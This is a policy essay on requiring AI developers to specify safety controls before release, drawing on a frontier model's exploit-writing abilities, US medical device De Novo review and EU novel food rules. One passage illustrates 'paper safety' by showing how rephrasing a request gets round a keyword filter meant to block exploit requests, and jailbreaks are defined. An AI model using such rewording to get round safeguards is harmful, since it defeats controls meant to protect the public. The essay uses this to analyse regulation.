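# Requiring developers to specify safety controls before releasing a novel AI capability

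## What the rule requires and what its terms mean

A proposed specification rule for artificial intelligence (AI) would bar a developer from releasing a system with a novel capability until it can state the controls that would keep that capability safe in use. Regulators of medical devices, foods, genetically modified organisms and aircraft apply this rule, or something close to it, to new products. In AI, the decision to release a system still rests mostly with the company that built it.

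The rule is harder to apply to AI because of the way companies build it. They train a large model on text and computer code, and the finished model sometimes has abilities that nobody intended. A developer can therefore have a product ready to sell before anyone has listed its hazards. Whether the rule makes sense for such products depends a good deal on what four of its words mean: novel, control, state (or specify) and release.

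### Novel

Under the rule, a capability is novel when the controls that developers already use on earlier systems do not cover its hazards. A regulator could instead ask whether any earlier system had an equivalent ability, or whether people will use the new system for a new purpose. These definitions can disagree about whether the same system's capability is novel.

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a machine. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

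Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws had earlier equivalents. Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), and engineers have long used fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input and watch for crashes. Its ability to write exploits had almost no earlier equivalent. When Carlini and colleagues set both models to work on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports something in between, a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed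 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, though Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three attempts out of ten. Whether an ability had an earlier equivalent therefore depends on how finely one describes it, and a regulator who relied on this test would have to settle the description first.

The model's capability more clearly counts as novel if the test is whether it creates a new hazard. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. Sophisticated computer break-ins were already possible, but few people had the skill to carry them out. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, uses a similar test in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. Frazier considers a threat novel if it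 used to be impossible, or possible only for a few well-resourced actors, but not if it is just a worse version of a familiar problem. Frazier concedes that reasonable people will disagree about particular cases.

Mythos Preview does not meet the new-use test, because engineers had already used Opus 4.6 to find and fix vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview does the same job better, but a rule that covered only new uses would not have applied to it.

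Existing regimes tend to combine the tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a medical device is equivalent to one already on the market only if it has the same intended use and either the same technology or a different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no different safety or effectiveness questions. The European Union has a looser counterpart for AI, a clause covering models "similarly safe or safer" than one whose safety the developer has already shown. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains three models at once, shows that one is safe, and applies similar protections to another.

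Whether a capability is novel also depends on whose earlier systems count. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts an approach based on capability itself with an incremental-risk approach, in which a government compares a model with what an adversary could already get elsewhere. Under the incremental approach, an ability stops being exceptional once enough rival products have it, even if none of them has adequate controls. The hazard test avoids that result, which is one reason to build the rule on it. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice the hazard before release, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to conclude that the existing controls are enough.

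### Control, specified and release

A control is any measure that lowers the risk of a product in use, such as a design limit, a test requirement, a restriction on who can use the product, a warning, monitoring, or a means of recall. Developers usually call a control on an AI model a safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards against misuse by what they do. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a model. For the flaw-finding model, one might be a classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks requests for exploits. Access safeguards keep dangerous users away from the model altogether, and one might limit exploit-writing to vetted security firms. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attackers learn. One might be a monthly test against new jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get round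 a model's safeguards.

Post-market monitoring, the organised collection of evidence about harm once a product is on sale, is a control that works only after release. The U.S. Code counts postmarket surveillance and patient registries among the measures that can make a medical device safe enough to sell, and AI companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to monitor their models in the same way. Monitoring lowers risk only if someone can act on the findings. A company can change or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers, so a promise to monitor those copies is a weak control.

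A control is specified when the developer has stated it precisely enough that an outsider could check whether it is in place. "A classifier screens every request, and accounts without identity checks cannot obtain working exploits" is precise enough, while "We will apply appropriate safeguards" is not. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers start from their own usage policies and turn each prohibition into a requirement. For example, a ban on carrying out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming, because a filter that stops an amateur may not slow down a criminal group.

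Release means making a system available to people outside its developer, whether to a few vetted users, to the public, or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can run and alter). Taken literally, this includes lending a model to an outside laboratory for testing. The rule needs an exception for such testing because outsiders must be able to try the controls before release. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, has an exception of this kind. A developer does not "deploy" a model under the law by giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

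Release is also a matter of degree. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Risk can vary even within a level. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a simple user interface puts a model within reach of malicious people with little computer skill, whether or not its weights are public.

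In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and uses the evidence from each step to decide the next. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a common sequence in which trusted partners or the public first use the model through an interface while the developer looks for dangerous features. The developer then releases the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. If a flaw turns up early, fewer people have been exposed to it and the developer can still update or withdraw every copy. Under the specification rule, each step is a separate release, so a developer about to admit a hundred users needs controls for that number and can leave the controls for a million until later.

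### Three strengths of the rule

At its weakest, the rule requires the developer to write the controls down. A stronger version also requires evidence that they work. The strongest requires someone outside the company to verify the controls. The AI Security Institute recommends a process that includes all three. Under it, developers state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, and document evidence that they work, which third parties gather or assess. Developers also plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether all of this is sufficient.

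A developer can satisfy the weakest version of the rule with a control that does nothing to reduce the hazard. Suppose the maker of the flaw-finding model writes that its system refuses any request containing the word "exploit". That is a specified control, and an outsider could confirm within a minute that the filter is running. But a thief can still get an exploit by asking for a program that makes a particular crash run a command of the user's choice. Safety engineers call such compliance "paper safety". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the term to safety documents that have become bureaucratic rubber-stamping.

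Evidence helps, though the developer usually chooses the tests. The word filter would score perfectly if every test request contained the word. Outside verification helps more, provided the outsider tries to defeat the control. An inspector who checks only that the filter is switched on has not verified that it works. The standard in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code that deals with the most advanced models, lies somewhere between evidence and outside verification. Companies that sign must describe all the safety measures they have put in place, how these meet the code's requirements (including robustness to attack) and what their limitations are. They must also pass on any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify having used none.

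### When a developer cannot specify the controls

If a developer cannot name the controls, the simplest of three possible consequences is a ban on releasing the system until it can. Signatories of the European Commission's code accept a similar requirement. If they cannot determine that a model's risks are acceptable, they must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add protections and assess it again.

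Restricted access is milder. The developer releases the system only to users who are unlikely to misuse it or who can help work out what the controls should be. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and had no plan to make it generally available. Anthropic first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them on a less dangerous model. Restricted access is an odd penalty, though, because a limit on users is itself a control. A developer that can specify who gets access, and why those users are safe, has arguably met the rule for that narrow release and failed it only for a wider one.

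The remaining possibility is a slower, case-by-case review. The U.S. Code requires premarket approval for medical devices that support life or may pose an unreasonable risk if too little information exists to write controls for them. The manufacturer must then show that the individual product is safe and effective. This kind of review needs a standard that applicants can read, because without one a developer cannot tell which controls to specify. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that American officials had been vetting AI models without such a standard, so nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release.

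### How the rule differs from its neighbours

A developer that releases a powerful model without stating its controls breaks the specification rule on the day of release. Under a general duty to be safe, the same developer may never have to answer for the release if the model causes no harm, because that duty requires a company to take care, and courts typically decide afterwards whether it did.

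A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards, whereas the specification rule determines what must exist before release. The European Commission's code combines the two by having signatories define measurable tiers of capability and outline the protections each tier would need. But a threshold covers only abilities that someone thought to list, and the specification rule is meant to cover unlisted ones as well.

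Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it on test evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for regulating the most advanced AI this way, partly because developers all build their models in similar stages, which would give a regulator natural checkpoints. The specification rule, by contrast, does not need a regulator. A company could adopt it as internal policy, and in the rule's weakest form nobody outside the company would have to agree that the controls were adequate. A regulator can also refuse approval for reasons unrelated to controls, for instance because a drug does not work.

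The concept closest to this rule is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to be used in a particular way and setting. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's example, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed.

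A developer can make a safety case without naming any controls. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A list of controls is not a safety case until someone explains why those controls are enough. Safety cases and control specifications overlap most when a model is plainly capable of harm and the argument has to rest on its safeguards, as in the example in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end, to justify a model they have already built, whereas engineers in aerospace or nuclear power start writing them when they start the design. The specification rule is open to the same objection, because its deadline is release, and by then the developer has made most of the choices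 that determine how dangerous the system is.

No AI law in force appears to state the rule explicitly. California requires large developers to publish how they apply protections against catastrophic risk, along with a report no later than the release of each new model, but it does not make release conditional on specified controls. The European code comes closer to the rule, but signing it is voluntary.

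### The case for the rule and the main objection

Supporters of the rule can argue that a developer must understand a hazard before it can name a control for it. An engineer has to know who might cause the harm, what they would get from the system, what they would do with it, and where someone could stop them. A developer that cannot name a control probably lacks some of this knowledge, and the rule exposes the gap while the developer still has the system in its hands. American medical device law uses similar reasoning when it places a high-risk product in the strictest class because there is "insufficient information" to determine that controls would make it safe. Supporters can add that a written list of controls gives others something to hold the developer to later.

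The main objection is that people can learn which controls a capability needs only by using it. Millions of users will try things no test team thought of, and attackers will look for jailbreaks as soon as the capability is released. A list of controls written before release will therefore miss some hazards the developer did not foresee, and delaying the release also delays the experience needed to correct the list. Buhl and colleagues make a narrower version of this argument about companies' own safety policies. They write that highly specific commitments may be inappropriate for more capable future systems, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. They would instead let a developer commit to an outcome, such as safeguards sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and argue in a safety case for each system that it has met that commitment.

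## US medical devices: special controls for a new type of device

The United States has applied something close to the specification rule to medical devices since 1997. A company with a new type of device can avoid the strictest form of review if it lists the device's risks, proposes controls for them, and persuades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the controls are good enough. Every later device of the same type must then meet those controls.

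### Why a new device starts in the strictest class

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, the baseline requirements for all devices, such as rules on manufacturing quality. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device because general controls alone do not make it safe enough. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires each manufacturer to show that its own product is safe and effective.

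Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, when the modern device law took effect, starts in class III, regardless of its risk and without any decision by the FDA. A new kind of bandage therefore starts in the same class as a new kind of heart valve. The agency explains this automatic classification in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2021), an order on a suction pump for treating wounds.

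A device can leave class III if the FDA finds it equivalent to one already on the market that does not need premarket approval. The manufacturer asks for this finding in a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. Congress created the De Novo request in 1997 for devices with no earlier equivalent. At first, a manufacturer could make a De Novo request only after filing a 510(k) and being turned down. Since 2012, it has been able to apply directly if it concludes that there is no suitable device to compare with its own.

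Starting a new type of device in class III also protects against hazards that nobody notices, which the hazard test for novelty would miss. A device maker that overlooks a hazard still has a class III device and must convince the FDA that controls would make it safe.

### What the manufacturer has to write down

Section 860.220 of the federal device regulations, in the eCFR's *De Novo Classification*, lists what a De Novo request must contain. Paragraph (a)(9) requires a summary of the "probable risks to health associated with use of the device", with proposed mitigations for each risk. If the manufacturer wants its device in class II, paragraph (a)(10) also requires "an initial draft proposal for applicable special controls" and an explanation of how those controls would provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

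The summary must cover risks that the manufacturer should reasonably know about, even if it never looked for them. The request must also include unfavourable published reports and any device failures during clinical studies. If a mitigation depends on a performance test or a label, the manufacturer must cite the pages that support it. The manufacturer must also update the request if new safety evidence arrives during the review.

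The controls can be detailed. For the wound pump, the FDA listed infection, electric shock and tissue damage among the risks. Manufacturers of such pumps must show, among other things, that the pump holds its pressure in a worst-case scenario, that its alarms go off in time, and that people can use it correctly after reading only the instructions, all of which an outsider could check.

This is the strongest version of the specification rule because the company states the controls and supplies the evidence, and the FDA examines both. The FDA can also inspect the company's facilities before it decides, to check whether the data are accurate or the manufacturing process is reliable.

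### Review and refusal

The FDA has 15 days to check that a request is complete and 120 days from receipt to grant or decline it. The agency's own target is looser, at 150 review days, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. It stops counting while it waits for an applicant to answer questions, which can take up to 180 days. The order in Innolitics' *Libre Duo 10 Day Continuous Dual Glucose Ketone Monitoring System* shows that the FDA received Abbott's request for a combined glucose and ketone monitor on 29 September 2025 and granted it about eleven months later, on 25 August 2026.

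Section 860.260 lists the grounds on which the FDA may decline a request. Some concern the applicant's conduct, such as a false statement, a material omission, or a clinical study that failed to protect its participants. Others concern the device, such as an inspection showing that the controls would not work. The FDA may also decline a request if the manufacturer makes significant, unrequested changes to the device's technology or uses after the review has begun. In a similar review of AI, a developer that replaced its model partway through could be declined for the same reason.

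The FDA says it generally declines to authorize a new type of device for one of three reasons: the controls are insufficient, the data are too limited to tell whether the controls are sufficient, or the probable benefits do not outweigh the probable risks. The agency can therefore refuse a device because its safety is uncertain, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

If the FDA declines the request, it explains what was wrong in a written order to the applicant. The device stays in class III and the company may not sell it, but the company can gather more data and file a new request, or apply for premarket approval.

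### How one company's controls bind its competitors

When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new regulation for that type of device and writes the special controls into it. A later manufacturer can then use the quicker 510(k) process if its device is equivalent and meets the controls. A device that does not meet them falls outside the type and goes back to class III. The Federal Register (2021) rule that set up the current procedure describes this as saving effort, because neither the FDA nor the second manufacturer has to start again. The first company therefore drafts requirements that its competitors will have to meet, although the FDA makes the final decision on them.

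Under the 2021 rule, the FDA must publish the controls in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, within 30 days of granting a request, but it has not always met this deadline. An order for one kind of medical imaging software appeared there in June 2026, more than three years after the classification applied. Competitors can learn the controls sooner because the FDA also posts the granting order on its website, usually with a summary of its reasons. But an AI regulator that copied the system would need to publish quickly because rival developers catch up fast.

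### When nobody can write the controls

Sometimes the FDA has too little information to establish special controls for a device. Under section 860.3 of the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the device then stays in class III, which has the strictest review, if it is life-supporting, potentially dangerous, or of substantial importance in preventing harm to health. A new implanted pump would therefore stay in class III. Any other device, such as a new foot massager, can go into class I, the least strict class, where only general controls apply.

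Premarket approval is a demanding alternative. The manufacturer must describe its production methods and facilities in full, and the FDA often inspects them before approving the product. Afterwards, the manufacturer must file annual reports and seek approval for many changes. The approval covers only one product and does not establish a set of controls for competitors to follow.

When nobody can specify the controls for a device, US law thus closes one route to market but leaves a harder one open. Banning AI systems whose controls nobody can specify would be stricter than this precedent. Following the precedent would require an agency capable of judging individual models, like the one in proposals for an "FDA for AI". It would also require a way to tell high stakes from low ones, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a pump.

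### IDx-DR, from request to special controls

IDx-DR is an AI test for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause vision loss. A clinic worker photographs each eye twice and sends the images to a server. If the images are good enough, the software recommends seeing an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, or returning in 12 months if it does not. According to Retinal Physician, IDx-DR was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

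The manufacturer, IDx, submitted its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April, 89 days later. The FDA's decision summary appears in *IDx-DR*, a page by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through FDA review.

IDx tested the system at ten primary care sites, the kind of clinic that would use it. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the trial, IDx recruited people with high long-term blood sugar to find enough serious cases. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and had one four-hour training session. At the same visit, a professional photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Three experienced readers graded those images without seeing the software's result, and their majority grade counted as the correct result.

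The trial had two thresholds, set in advance. The software had to reach a sensitivity of 85% (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and a specificity of 82.5% (the share of people without it whom it clears). Complete results were available for 819 participants:

| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.9% to 92.9% |
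| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.9% to 93.1% |

The software passed on both measures, but only narrowly on sensitivity, where the lower end of the confidence interval was below the threshold. Another 35 people had no completed expert grading, and if all of them had had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software detected everyone whose retinopathy was above a moderate grade, so the cases it missed were mostly less urgent. But it missed 3 of the 19 people in whom a separate scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

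IDx also checked whether the software's result depended on who took the pictures. It had 24 people photographed ten times each by three operators using two cameras. For 23 of the people, the result was the same every time, and for the other person it was the same nine times out of ten.

The FDA identified three risks and matched each with controls:

| Risk | Special controls |
|---|---|
| A false alarm leads to unnecessary medical procedures | Clinical testing; software testing and hazard analysis; a protocol for technical changes |
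| A missed case delays examination or treatment | The same controls, plus labelling |
| The operator fails to take usable images | Labelling; training; tests of whether people can operate the system |

The regulation's special controls require manufacturers to provide a training programme and test its effect on users. Manufacturers must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The label must warn that the device does not look for other diseases and that follow-up care is critical. The software documentation must describe the algorithm and explain how the manufacturer will manage failures that could produce an incorrect patient report.

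The special controls require manufacturers to measure a test's accuracy under realistic conditions and report confidence intervals, but they set no minimum for sensitivity or specificity. The manufacturer of a competing device with 60% sensitivity could do all the required tests and publish the result on the label. The FDA would then have to block the device at the 510(k) stage by finding that it was not as safe and effective as IDx-DR. Safety therefore still depends partly on a reviewer's judgement, even when the regulation specifies controls.

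It also depends on ordinary medical practice. The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings may find it, and partly because people with diabetes are supposed to see an eye specialist regularly anyway. IDx had also narrowed the problem by limiting the product to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, to sale on prescription, and to one model of camera. With two possible diagnoses and a defined group of patients, it is feasible to list most of what can go wrong. A list for a chatbot that answers any medical question would be much longer and much less certain to be complete.

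Later companies have used the controls. According to Innolitics, in November 2022 the FDA cleared AEYE-DS, a rival test for the same disease in the same group of patients, under the device type that IDx-DR had created. The Federal Register had published the official order on that type, *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022), only ten months earlier.

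### How experience supplies the missing controls

The FDA can move a device type from class III to a lower class only if the controls in that class would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Section 513(e) of the device law lets the agency use new information to reclassify types on sale before the 1976 law, and section 513(f)(3) covers newer types that were automatically placed in class III. Companies sell the first products under individual approval, and the agency can use what it learns from those products to write special controls for the rest.

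A recent case involved two devices that help dermatologists decide whether to biopsy a suspicious patch of skin. The FDA approved MelaFind, which analyses images taken at several wavelengths, in 2011, and Nevisense, which measures electrical impedance, in 2017. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026) moved both to class II in March 2026. To write the controls, the agency drew on the MelaFind application, published research, and its databases of adverse events and recalls.

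This took almost fifteen years from the first approval. Part of the delay is a legal requirement that the FDA wait six years after approving a product before using certain safety data from the application to reclassify that type of device. The wait protects the first company's investment but slows learning. AI developers' test results raise the same conflict, and a six-year wait would outlast several generations of models.

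At a meeting in July 2022, most members of the FDA's outside advisory panel said there was not enough information to establish special controls, and they wanted more evidence of how the devices performed in real use. Some doctors and companies commented that no uniform set of tests could suit every device of this type. The FDA replied that it does not need real-world data to establish special controls, and that the law allows it to write them from experience with a single device. It agreed that one study design would not fit every device, but said the controls could set requirements and leave the design to each manufacturer.

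The agency tightened the controls in response. Unlike the controls for IDx-DR, they now include a numerical threshold. A device must detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the manufacturer gives a clinical justification for a lower figure. Manufacturers must test across ages, body sites and skin types, and must tell users which patients the algorithm was trained on. They must also collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the evidence gathered before then is enough.

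I think the FDA's reply is convincing for these two devices, mainly because the order is narrow. It applies only to devices that trained physicians use alongside their own judgement. The algorithms in MelaFind and Nevisense are fixed, and the FDA expects that a continually changing algorithm would very likely raise new safety questions and fall outside the device type. The panel's doubts carry more weight for products without such limits, including most general-purpose AI.

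It is less clear how well special controls work once devices are on sale. Measuring that would require comparing recalls and injuries among De Novo devices and other devices, adjusted for how many patients use each and how dangerous their conditions are. For the skin-device order, the FDA consulted adverse event and recall records to understand the risks of one device type, and those devices had reached the market through premarket approval, so the order doesn't provide this comparison. One commenter said doctors in Europe had used similar devices for several years without any meaningful harm that the commenter knew of, but this is weak evidence because a missed cancer may never be traced to the device.

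### Controls for a product that changes

AI devices raise a further problem, because the manufacturer can retrain the software after the FDA has reviewed it. IDx wrote a protocol that defined how large a change could be before it needed a new 510(k). A predetermined change control plan goes further by describing which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time.

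The maker of an eye test might want to retrain its software every year on new images. Its plan could require each new version to match the old one on a fixed set of test images, for every group of patients, and commit the company to keeping the old version if the new one fails. This sets a control on each version before it is built. The plan would not cover changes it does not describe, such as using the software to look for glaucoma.

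The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, according to Covington (2026), a law firm's review of FDA policy. This was several years before Congress explicitly authorised them and the agency wrote formal guidance. The imaging software in the late Federal Register order has the plan in the name of its device type. Regulators worked out the controls for a new problem case by case and wrote the general rule later, and Covington suggests that policy on generative AI could develop similarly.

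### Devices built on large language models

Generative AI strains this system because its outputs are open-ended. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and none enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to an UpDoc product, cleared by the FDA through a 510(k) in December 2025, that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device. If so, the product reached the market because its maker had confined the model to a task with known controls.

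In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate these devices. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on a poison ivy rash would rank low, and advice on adjusting insulin would rank high even though the software only provides information.

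Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of, for instance, whether it recognises an emergency, stays within its intended role when a user pushes it to go further, and indicates when it is uncertain. The manufacturer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records to a prospective trial. One option is to run the device in a clinic while hiding its answers from the people providing care.

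Benchmarks need a passing score. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that manufacturers normally derive such criteria from the requirements they set when they design a device, and that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative AI. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before the discussion of risk and testing. This is the specification problem again, since a developer has to say what the device should and should not do before anyone can test whether the controls work.

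The most consequential question the FDA asks in the paper is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics, whose clients would save money under such a trade, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomes the attention to monitoring, but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

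Monitoring is also harder when the device maker does not own the underlying model. A supplier could update the model and change the device's behaviour, and the device maker might not know why. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially tell the agency about their training data, known failures and plans for updates. It is not obvious why a developer would volunteer this. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the agency's request for views on the paper drew hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies.

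The FDA has begun to let a small number of unauthorised devices reach patients while their makers collect evidence. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which opened to applicants in January 2026, the agency can agree not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation. It plans to admit about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care, including depression and anxiety. Two of the first four companies use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

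In AI terms, the pilot is a staged release. It allows devices to be used before full authorisation but still largely requires developers to specify safety controls. Devices that could cause serious harm are not eligible, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The FDA asks prospective participants for safety data, a plan that sufficiently mitigates the risks to patients, and a schedule for reporting problems, perhaps every six months. It expects them to apply for full authorisation later, using the data they have collected.

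The FDA's device rules cover products with a medical purpose, so they usually don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot, even when people use it as a therapist. In one survey cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models said they had used one for mental health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of such products whether or not companies market them for health. A rule requiring AI developers to specify controls would have the same gap if it also relied on intended use, because a developer could avoid specifying controls for a hazardous capability by not advertising it.

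## EU novel foods: conditions of use set before sale

European Union (EU) law prohibits every use of a new food except those on an official list. This leaves companies less room to avoid the rules than American device makers have, who can often avoid the device rules by not claiming a medical purpose. The list also states what the food must consist of and, where necessary, how much people may eat, what the label must include and what the company must monitor. The current law, *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015), replaced a 1997 law and has applied since January 2018.

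### Novelty by date

A food is novel if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, when the earlier law took effect, and if it belongs to at least one of ten categories. The categories include foods with a new molecular structure, foods from algae, fungi or cell cultures, and foods made by a new production process that significantly changes their composition.

This test depends on a food's history, not its hazards. Chia seeds counted as novel in Europe although people in Central America had eaten them for centuries. Raw oysters regularly make people ill but did not count as novel. As with new types of device in American law, the rule applies whether or not anyone has noticed a hazard, so a company with a new algae oil needs authorisation even if it is certain the oil is harmless.

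Applying the 1997 cutoff still requires judgement because the regulation does not define consumption to a "significant degree". The company must check whether its food is novel. If it is unsure, it must consult the country where it plans to sell first, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide whether the food is novel. A new use can also make an old ingredient novel. For example, if Europeans took a substance only in food supplements before 1997, a company needs authorisation to put it in biscuits.

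A fixed date for deciding what counts as novel would soon become outdated in AI. If a regulator had chosen January 2023, much of what people now use AI models for would count as novel. The regulator would have to keep moving the date or authorise new abilities very quickly.

### From application to the Union list

The applicant first drafts the controls, as an American manufacturer does with special controls. The applicant must describe the food, its composition and its production process, and supply scientific evidence that the food poses no safety risk. The applicant must also propose conditions of use and labelling, or give a verifiable reason why these are unnecessary.

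The Commission then normally asks the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, for an opinion. EFSA has nine months to give it, or longer if it needs more data from the applicant. If the data do not arrive by the agreed date, EFSA bases its opinion on the evidence it has.

EFSA only assesses the risk. The Commission then has seven months from the opinion's publication to put a draft authorisation to a committee of the member states. The Commission has to consider EFSA's opinion, the precautionary principle and "other legitimate factors". If the committee cannot reach an opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the draft, so the food stays off the market. The whole procedure should take about a year and a half, without extensions.

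Every authorised food gets an entry on the Union list. The entry for an algae oil might fix its purity, allow it in cereal bars up to a certain amount per 100 grams, and require a label that names the algae. Any company can normally sell a food that matches the entry. But if the authorisation depended on the applicant's own unpublished studies, that applicant can get the sole right to sell the food for five years, unless a competitor produces its own evidence or gets the applicant's agreement.

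After the food goes on sale, companies must immediately tell the Commission about new scientific information that might affect the safety assessment, and about any ban or restriction in a non-EU country where they sell the food. The Commission can require monitoring, change the conditions of use or take the food off the list.

### Twenty-five years of use elsewhere

A company can use a shorter route for a traditional food from outside the Union. It must show that a significant number of people in at least one non-EU country have eaten the food as part of their customary diet for at least 25 years. It submits records of this history and the food's detailed composition instead of the usual scientific evidence of safety. It must still propose conditions of use and labelling, or justify leaving them out.

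EFSA and the member states then have four months to raise reasoned safety objections. If nobody objects, the Commission must authorise the food without delay. A single valid objection blocks this route, and the company then has to file an application with data that answer the objection. EFSA has six months to assess the application.

EU law accepts part of the main objection to the specification rule, which is that people learn what controls a product needs by using it. If a population has eaten a fruit for a generation, that experience can replace much of the laboratory work. But the law accepts this evidence only for foods that come from farming, gathering, hunting or fishing. It excludes foods with new molecular structures and foods significantly changed by a new production process, presumably because experience of eating a fruit is weak evidence about a concentrated extract of it.

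Experience is also much more likely to reveal that a food causes vomiting or severe allergic reactions than that it slightly raises the risk of a common disease decades later. People in South Asia chewed areca nut for centuries before epidemiologists established that it causes mouth cancer. Scientists can point out such a problem during the four-month window, but only if somebody has already studied it.

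With the traditional-food route, Europeans benefit from evidence that other people produced by taking the risk first, usually without anyone planning it as a test, so the route also doesn't show that selling first is a good way to learn. An AI developer could make a similar argument for releasing a model in Europe after a year of use in America, but it would be reasonable only if the model and its safeguards were the same in both places and someone had recorded any harm.

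### Plant-sterol spreads

Plant sterols resemble cholesterol and reduce how much of it the gut absorbs. In July 2000, under the earlier law, the Commission authorised Unilever to sell spreads with added sterols. Trials had shown that the spreads lowered cholesterol but also somewhat lowered blood levels of beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A.

The trials could not show who would buy the spreads or how much people would eat. Families might share a tub with small children, who had no reason to lower their cholesterol. The Commission therefore required Unilever to monitor sales and consumers as a condition of the authorisation.

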